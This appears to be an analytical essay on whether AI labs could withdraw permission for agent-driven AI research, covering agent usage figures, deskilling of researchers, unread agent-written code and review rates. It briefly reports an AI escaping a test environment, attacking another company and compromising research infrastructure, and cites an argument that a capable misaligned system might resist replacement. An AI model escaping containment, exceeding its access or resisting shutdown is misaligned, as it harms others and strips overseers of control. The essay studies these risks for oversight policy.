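# Revoking authorization for automated AI research once labs depend on it

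## What is authorized, and what withdrawing it would mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI agents to develop new AI models, from coding and experiments to review and decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or running an experiment, with little human input. For most of the field's history, people drove every step. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of the work to AI. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) for the safety organization Apollo Research.

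The proposed authorization is a time-limited permission to use agents for stated kinds of AI research. A regulator or a lab's own governing body could grant it. No lab is known to need one today, so withdrawal is hypothetical for now, but labs already rely on agents in ways that would make it difficult.

### How a lab does its research

A single improvement to a model, such as a better way of choosing its training data, goes through several steps. Someone has to think of it and judge it worth trying. Someone then writes the code, devises a test of whether the change helps, runs an experiment on a small model, watches for crashes and interprets the results. If the results look good, the change competes for a place in the next large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new flagship model, and senior people decide whether that run goes ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*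 (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, describes much the same sequence and warns that a failure at any step can hold up all of it.

Most labs divide AI research between two jobs, research scientist and research engineer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the tasks are split. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret puzzling results and allocate computing power. Engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. In practice, the jobs overlap. OpenAI uses a finer division, borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

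Agents entered AI research through engineering work. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest part of what agents produced for OpenAI's researchers. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable rises in technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output.

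The agents' success varied by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November results that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which means writing the software that runs a trained model. OpenAI also found that, in the first seven months of the year, people had intervened to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

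Toner and colleagues describe how labs use language models at massive scale within the training process itself, to filter training data and grade answers, work that once needed human judgment. A model that only grades answers is hardly an agent in the sense above, since it carries out no multi-step task, but a lab that had to replace it with human graders would notice the loss immediately. Anyone drafting an authorization would have to say whether it covers such models, because that affects how much AI use a withdrawal would stop.

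### How much of it agents now do

Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of research from people to agents a handoff, and they divide it into work, review and decisions. Work means execution, which includes code, data and the reward signals that shape a model in training. They judge that the labs are close to having handed all of this over. Review means checking what agents have done. Other AI systems do most of this too, and people look at well under 0.01% of agent activity.

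Decisions have shifted to AI less than other parts of research. They include setting the direction of research and approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a big training run or a model release. People at both companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, and OpenAI wrote in September that people set its priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems." Smaller choices are less strictly reserved for people. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful part left to a person.

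Independent researchers proposed a six-level automation scale, AL0 to AL5, which Anthropic has used on itself. AL0 means no AI involvement, and AL5 means full autonomy. At AL3, "AI collaborates," agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, "AI leads," an agent takes a high-level request and does most of the task from end to end, while people supervise, correct and approve.

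| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People do the work, with no AI or with lighter help than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large chunks, people direct closely | Roughly two thirds (the remainder) |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of the task, people supervise and approve | 26% |
| AL5 | Agents work with full autonomy | None in any category measured |

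The 26% figure is the most important to track because it was under 1% in February. It comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published voluntarily using figures it compiled itself, though it plans to bring in outside evaluators. An average like this can hide large differences between research areas. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may still be involved in most work across a company while agents lead every task in one line of research. The fact that an agent leads a task also doesn't mean that people couldn't do it, since a person may have done it the year before.

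Anthropic also reports that, as of November, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, how much of it mattered, or how long people would have needed to write the part that did. OpenAI concedes that its own statistics on code volume are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how code volume relates to research progress.

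OpenAI's main measure is the agent-workday, which is one agent running for eight hours. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organization ran for less time in total than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports the latest figure, 5.7. Using the conversion in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the August ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, and the latest equals 45.6.

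The measure counts agents' running time, including that of any subagents they start, so it doesn't show that agents do almost six times as much research as people. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. A single large project can also raise the total a lot. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to about 110,000 agent-workdays. Pistillo and colleagues expect any ratio of human to AI effort to be inflated from now on, and that seems right.

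The two companies' figures are not directly comparable either. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted six hours of agent time for every employee hour in August, which looks like twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month. But they counted only interactive agents and compared their time with the hours of Anthropic's employees generally, whereas OpenAI's figure covers most agent use within its research organization.

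The best outside estimate of how much faster the research goes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator and had unusual access to the company's data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping researchers. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, a doubling of pace is much less than 90% of the code or 5.7 workdays would suggest, and it is closer to what a lab would lose by revoking authorization.

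### Four ways for a permission to stop

Suppose a regulator allows a lab to use agents for coding and experiments until June 30. The permission is default-off if it ends on that date unless someone decides to renew it. It could then stop in any of these ways:

- Lapse: June 30 passes and nobody has renewed it.
- Refusal: the lab asks for a renewal and the regulator turns it down.
- Revocation: the regulator withdraws the permission early, in March perhaps, after an accident.
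- Suspension: the regulator halts it for a set time, say 60 days, after which it resumes.

For the lab, expiry, revocation and suspension differ mostly in how much warning they give. An expiry date is known from the start, so a lab that takes it seriously can train people and put work in order beforehand. Revocation and suspension may both come without warning, but a suspension is temporary, so a lab might sensibly keep its staff waiting and change nothing.

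Rollback follows any of them. It is the return to research done by people, either alone or with a fallback model, which is an earlier or weaker AI model that the lab may still use. How far back the lab has to go depends on what the permission covered. If it covered only work that agents lead, ending it would affect about a quarter of Anthropic's research as of August, and the lab could continue at AL3 with people directing more closely. If it covered everything from AL3 upward, ending it would affect more than 90%. Proposals to withdraw "automated research" that don't name a level could mean either.

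Labs today expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause when something goes wrong. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that it is not obvious that any of these options would remain available against a misaligned system much more capable than people, since it might resist being replaced. Rollback in the sense used here can fail much sooner, even with perfectly obedient agents, if the people who are to take over cannot do the work.

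The nearest thing to a real case is a suspension that OpenAI imposed on itself. In the summer of 2026, its AI broke out of a test environment and, as Fortune (2026) reported, attacked the company Hugging Face. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on the newest models it meant to deploy, while other research continued.

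On August 7, OpenAI placed further limits on one model, Astra, because of its possible hacking ability. In the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. So a lab can quickly stop part of its research when it wants to, and the freed resources go to work that is still permitted. But OpenAI was restricting the training of models, while revoking authorization would stop researchers from using coding agents. OpenAI described no such halt, so the episode doesn't show whether they could manage without them.

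### Whether any rule requires such a permission

No rule in force appears to require a renewable permit for automated AI research. California and New York require large developers to publish or keep safety frameworks and similar documents, and companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have promised to send the EU's AI Office reports on their models. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed frameworks largely do not require companies to disclose anything specific about handoff, and they recommend a reporting standard rather than a permit. Toner and colleagues had noted the same gap in the transparency laws in January. OpenAI favors a duty to publicly track progress toward self-improving AI and acknowledges that none exists. Bills pending in Congress would give US officials emergency powers, which differ from a permit with an end date.

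The companies have internal approvals of a sort, with named executives and safety committees signing off on major steps. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which. Its safety policy also sets thresholds for automated research. Unlike a default-off permission, these let research continue until somebody concludes that the company has crossed the line, which can be hard to settle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Such doubt leaves the agents running under a threshold, whereas a default-off permission would leave them stopped unless those who wanted to continue won the argument before the expiry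 date.

### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three things that a working withdrawal would need.

Two measures describe how well a lab could work without its agents. Dependence is the share of its present research output that would disappear if the agents were gone. Recovery time is how long the lab would need after rollback to reach a stated level of output without them. The usage figures above measure neither. If Claude writes 90% of the code, dependence might be far below 90%, because people could write the important part themselves. It might also be higher, if they can no longer follow the code they would have to build on.

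Enforcing the stop would require someone outside the lab who could tell whether it was complying. Even a lab that could work by hand might quietly keep using agents, or use the fallback model for more than the rules allow.

A regulator may have the legal power and technical means to withdraw authorization and still renew it every time, because refusing would cause too much loss or because a rival lab would gain from it. If the authority is the lab's own board, withdrawal would mean giving up the company's lead.

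## Staff cuts and the loss of research skills

How well a lab could work without its agents depends first on its people, who would immediately have to take over writing code, finding bugs and watching training runs. A lab can lose the ability to do this work by hand in four ways, some much faster than others.

Layoffs are the fastest and most visible way for a lab to lose research skills. A company can dismiss thousands of people in a day, or shrink less visibly by not replacing those who leave. People who stay but stop practicing lose their skills more slowly, probably over months. If a lab fails to train junior researchers, the effects can take years to appear, because senior researchers who learned to do the work by hand can cover for them until they leave. When a team that shared a way of working breaks up, its know-how can disappear even if every member still has a job, possibly without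 anyone noticing until it is needed again.

### Whether labs have cut their researchers

Meta has come closest to replacing staff with AI agents. In spring 2026, it cut 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta's leaders then explored shrinking some teams by up to 60% under a plan called Project OT, but cancelled the second round of layoffs when the company's agents underdelivered. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, gives the same reason for the cancellation. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, describes low morale and a mercenary culture afterwards.

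The 10% figure covers all of Meta, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it is a poor guide to what happened to the company's AI researchers. If anything, the abandoned plan is evidence that Meta still needed its staff in August.

The two labs with the best data on agent use have expanded their staff or planned to. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the share filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, including in research, though it may have missed that target. Nothing in this reporting shows a frontier lab cutting researchers because agents had taken over their work.

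So staff cuts are weak evidence that withdrawing authorization has become impossible. Anthropic has more than five times as many employees as it had two years ago, though many of them work in sales or other jobs far from research.

Growth also reduces the share of Anthropic's employees who have worked there without much help from Claude. Even if none of the original 940 has left, more than four in five employees have joined since the start of 2025. Many of them have probably done research by hand elsewhere, but most have probably never done so at Anthropic.

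Researchers also move between labs. Luke Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in August, having rejoined OpenAI earlier in the year after working at Thinking Machines Lab. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes the move as the latest case of a leading researcher jumping between rival labs. Know-how that leaves a lab this way stays in the industry, so the lab could in principle hire it back. It might struggle to do so if only its own authorization were revoked, since its rivals could still offer candidates the use of agents.

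### Skills that fade in people who stay

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year before, and estimated a productivity gain of 50%. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Some engineers still worried about losing their skills. One said that people who hunt for a bug themselves read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learn how the system works along the way. They miss that learning when Claude finds the bug. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI. Anthropic calls the larger worry a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode.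 A few engineers said they sometimes did tasks by hand that Claude could handle, to keep their skills sharp.

The study relied on what people said they felt and did not test them. They answered to their own employer under their own names, and those with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The study is also old for this subject. The best model its respondents had was Claude Opus 4, and a year later agents led about a quarter of the company's research.

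*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Selsam admitted that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A colleague who goes by the pseudonym roon thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks suggest that the habit of reading code faded quickly, but they are only two anecdotes, and researchers who no longer read code may still be able to.

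Measurements of skill loss come from outside the AI labs, and the best-known case is from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during the examination. Doctors there still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

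In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI may not have caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, though the fall is alarming if it did. The study was not randomized, the two groups of patients may have differed, and the centers were busier in the second period, so tired doctors might explain some of the drop. The ability to design an experiment also may not fade in the same way or as fast as the ability to spot a growth on a moving image, which depends on sustained attention.

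Research on pilots is useful here because it distinguishes manual skills from cognitive ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were still mostly able to scan the instruments and control the aircraft, though they rarely practiced either. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step, or recognizing that an instrument had failed. How well they retained these skills seemed to depend on how closely they followed what the automation was doing.

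If researchers lose skills the way pilots do, they will still be able to write a loop in Python after two years of directing agents, but they will be more likely to lose the ability to keep track of an experiment's state and notice when something is wrong.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect such findings and argue that long use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight needs, including vigilance and critical analysis. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to step in when it matters. They describe users of coding agents who approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

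This is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns older automation or tasks like essay writing. Its argument is still particularly relevant to a lab that returns to a fallback model. That model would be a weaker assistant than the one the lab had just lost, so staff would have to catch more mistakes when they were most out of practice at supervising.

### New hires who learn with an assistant

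*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people acquire skills while working with AI, which is a separate question from whether they lose skills they already have. The experiment recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Half were randomly assigned a chat assistant that could write the complete answer if asked, and the other half worked without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

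In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15% rather than the 17% they state, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance on either figure (p = 0.01). The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

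The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. This is a problem for a lab facing the withdrawal of authorization, because troubleshooting is one of the jobs that OpenAI's researchers have most readily given to agents.

Within the AI group, scores varied enormously with how people used the assistant:

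| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
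| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven participants who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those with no AI. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own way of working, so this doesn't show that a lab can protect its junior researchers' skills by teaching them to ask good questions. Curious people, for example, may well both ask more and learn more.

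The trial has other limits. The quiz came minutes after a short session with one library, so it doesn't measure what a junior researcher knows after two years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and only answered questions. Anthropic expects agents that do the whole job to have a stronger effect. This seems likely, because someone who hands over the job has even less reason to think about it.

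Anthropic also describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. A senior researcher who picks up a new tool through an agent may therefore know it less well than their experience suggests. Mitchell and colleagues likewise cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI in areas just outside their specialty.

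In the trial's first pilot study, 35% of the group that was meant to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then gave explicit warnings, but about 25% still used it in the second pilot. The participants were crowd workers doing a paid task, not employees being watched by a regulator, but the results show how hard it is to suspend the habit of using AI by instruction alone.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares cohorts of learners and finds that newer cohorts practice in a different style, one consistent with AI use. Its tests rule out two other explanations, that the style merely reflects skill and that established users had taken up AI, but they don't show that AI caused the change.

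Juniors also learn from seniors, and by August 2025 some of that learning at Anthropic had already moved to Claude. One employee took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. About half of the staff said their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed, while others collaborated less. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Even if that is true, a revocation could leave juniors without this way of learning.

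### Know-how that a team holds in common

Some of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by working together and documents do not capture it. One of the Anthropic engineers kept certain tasks away from Claude because they required a great deal of knowledge about how the team's code worked. Claude would not have that knowledge by default, and explaining it would have taken the engineer longer than doing the tasks.

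People spread this kind of knowledge when they ask each other for help, and at OpenAI they now ask less. Office hours are emptier, and according to figures OpenAI published, the number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support from other teams. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people.

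OpenAI says this removed a bottleneck, and it probably did. The team that ended its help sessions spent the time improving its systems. But answering questions also taught the support teams what tended to go wrong, and the people who asked learned which colleagues knew what. The post counts show that researchers exchange fewer questions, but don't measure how much they know. Still, if agents now supply most of the answers and their authorization were withdrawn, researchers would go back to colleagues who had stopped collecting answers.

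The United States once had to recover lost tacit knowledge at considerable expense. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until the late 1980s, and the government later dismantled the facility. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank when it set out to extend the W76's life.

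The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) forgot how to make a material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left, according to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Relearning the process added about $69 million to the refurbishment program's costs and delayed the program by at least a year.

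Better records would have helped only partly. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains that new material made by the historical process still didn't come out right. The original ingredients had contained an essential impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. Fogbank's original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or told their successors.

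AI labs are in most respects better placed than the Fogbank program was. They log nearly every change to their code, and their facilities are running. If authorization were withdrawn, their researchers' skills would have gone unused for only a year or two, and most of the relevant people would still work at the lab or for a competitor. A year's delay from lost know-how alone therefore looks like a pessimistic guess. But agents may have worked out some of a lab's current methods without any person ever learning them, whereas Americans had once known how to make Fogbank.

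### Whether directing agents keeps the skills that matter

Some engineers at Anthropic thought the worry was misplaced because programming has moved to higher levels before. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, later ones left that to their programming languages, and few people regret the change. On this view, someone who directs agents is practicing the skills that matter now, such as deciding what to build and judging whether the result is good.

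People at the labs still set the direction of research, so they would be in practice at it if authorization were revoked. Directing agents also seems to lead people to attempt a wider range of work. Backend engineers at Anthropic, for example, built user interfaces that they said they could not have built alone.

Staff who use AI to work outside their training may lose that ability when they lose the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The more work a lab's staff can do only with AI, the more the lab depends on it.

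The comparison with programming languages also fails when authorization can be revoked. Programmers can safely forget how to manage memory because nobody is going to take their programming languages away, but a lab could lose its agents if their authorization lapsed. People would then have to resume the debugging, experiments and infrastructure maintenance they had handed over, and practice at setting direction helps only a little with those tasks. One engineer objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will someday return to the way it was before Claude 3.5, and doubted that it would. That is a sensible bet for an individual planning a career, but if everyone at a lab makes it, nobody there will keep up the skills needed if the agents are withdrawn.

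Another engineer admitted to losing skills but wasn't troubled, because they "could come back if they ever needed to." This is probably right, up to a point. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that relearning is quicker than learning. A month after memorizing lists of nonsense syllables, he could relearn them in about a fifth less time than they first took. The saving was modest, but nonsense syllables are about the worst case, and someone who has programmed for ten years should retain much more.

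General research on skill decay is less comforting. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier studies and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that the loss was greater for mental tasks, which make up nearly all of research work, than for physical ones.

The Polish study did not follow the doctors for long enough to see whether their detection rate recovered once they knew about the drop, and no lab appears to have published how quickly its researchers readjust to working without agents. A lab could easily find out by taking the agents away from one team for a few weeks, which would also help it prepare for revocation. Until a lab does this, any figure is a guess, but researchers who were still writing most of their own code in 2024 seem more likely to struggle for a few weeks or months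 than for years.

That estimate applies only to people relearning skills they once had. Someone who started in 2026 and has always worked through agents would be learning to debug a training run for the first time, with fewer practiced senior colleagues to ask. Such people must be a small minority of research staff today, since most researchers trained before agents were any good, but their share will rise with each year of hiring.

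## Code and experiments that no person understands

After a rollback, a lab's researchers would take over a large body of code that agents wrote. General programming skill would not be enough, because they would also need to know how this code works and why it was written that way.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge is the main product of programming and that the program text is secondary. He called the knowledge a theory, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to make an unplanned change.

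Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it, and had the full code, written design discussions and personal advice from the team that built it. Even so, several of the second team's major proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first team spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the first team's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

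In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

Naur's claim that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible" is too strong as a prediction. He had two cases and no experiment, and a new team's theory could differ from the original and still be good enough to work with. The compiler case does show that good documents may not stop capable, motivated people from making bad changes without realizing it. Naur also expected a program's theory to be completely lost only rarely, since a new team would normally know something of what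 the old one knew. That is less safe to assume about code written by agents, because perhaps no person ever held its theory.

### Cognitive debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) describes a student team building a software product in a course Storey taught. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

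Storey uses the term cognitive debt for the gap between what a software system does and what its team understands of it. Technical debt is the messy code and hurried shortcuts that make later changes harder, and people and tools can look for it in the code. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team may not understand even a clean, well-tested codebase. Storey also describes intent debt, the lack of any record of what the system is for and why its builders chose one design over another. Agents may reduce technical debt by tidying code while cognitive and intent debt grow.

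*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of what software engineers say about cognitive debt, defines it as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding it needs for its present or future work. While agents do the work, a team may need to understand rather little. If the agents' authorization were revoked, the same team would suddenly need to understand much more, even though the code had not changed. A lab could therefore carry a large debt for years without visible harm.

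Even an experienced person working alone can lose their understanding of a project. In *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, Willison (2026) describes adding whole features to personal projects by prompting, without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but Willison got lost in the projects and could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

One of Storey's warning signs is that team members lose track of who knows what and each turn to AI instead of to one another. The emptier help sessions at OpenAI may be an example.

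### How a lab stops reading its own code

The simplest cause is volume. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It is a better guide to how much more code there is to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews with one developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another who described a growing backlog of changes awaiting review.

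A team at OpenAI went further and stopped writing code by hand. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Lopopolo, a member of the team, describes how it built an internal software product with Codex, the company's coding agent. The team started with an empty repository (the shared store of a project's code) in August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests and documentation, all written by Codex. By then the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

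That comes to about 670 lines per pull request. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for more than 2,000 new lines a day, probably more than anyone could read closely while also directing agents. The team didn't try to read them all closely. People could review changes but didn't have to, and the team handed nearly all review to other agents, which sent each change back to Codex until they approved it. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Then they gave most of that work to agents too, which removed one of their remaining reasons to look at the code.

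Lopopolo writes that the team's repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility." The code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, and the team accepts this as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents.

This arrangement might also help a human team. An agent cannot use what people keep in their heads or in chat threads, so the engineers had Codex put design documents, plans and decision logs into the repository, and automated checks keep the structure consistent. Many human-written projects have far worse records. A team that took over would therefore have less intent debt than usual, but it would still have to learn a million lines of code that no person had written or, in many cases, read. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of such a system will hold together over years. The project was a deliberate experiment on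 an ordinary software product, so it shows how far a team can go without reading code but is weak evidence of how far OpenAI's research teams have gone.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity across the labs as a whole, based on what the companies publish about safety monitoring. OpenAI's reporting implies that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions received further review after an automated check. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two per thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million.

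These figures cover only reviews that start when a monitor suspects harmful behavior. They leave out researchers who read an agent's code before using it, so we can't infer from them how much of the code people understand. Also, most transcripts probably aren't worth reading. Pistillo and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a frontier developer's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

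People who skip one result are less likely to understand the next, which builds on it. Bodkin and colleagues quote more from the two OpenAI researchers who said that people had largely stopped reading raw code. Roon saw "no choice" but to have a second copy of the model Astra read and use what the first had produced. Selsam wrote that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world." An Anthropic employee described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why." These are candid remarks by three people, and they don't show how common the problem is.

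Bodkin and colleagues also give a hypothetical example involving experiments. A team has a program that tries out many training settings, scores the results and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of it. When a run stops early, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could be ranked best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team's leader understands the overall design and can defend it, but wrongly believes that the program ignores runs that stop early. That mistake could have spoiled months of other people's results.

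### Review in open-source AI projects

No frontier lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand agents' work. As a proxy, Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in public AI projects on GitHub. Their sample covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

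Over that time, the code submitted by the median regular contributor rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700. By the end, roughly 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use, such as an agent's signature. The true share must be higher, since many tools leave no trace.

| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
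|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% to 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 44% to 55% | 20% | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.8 |

People still formally review most changes. The gap between changes with and without AI disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests. The low rate for high-volume accounts (those that merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter) partly reflects which projects were in the sample. In repositories that were active throughout, their rate was 44% in June. The researchers also did not check whether these accounts used AI.

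Comments per line fell more steeply, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers pay less attention. Their totals suggest a milder reading, in which reviewers comment only a little less on each change but the changes are much bigger. Reviewers left an average of about 1.4 comments on each pull request they reviewed in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detected AI. Meanwhile, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI, and to 770 with it.

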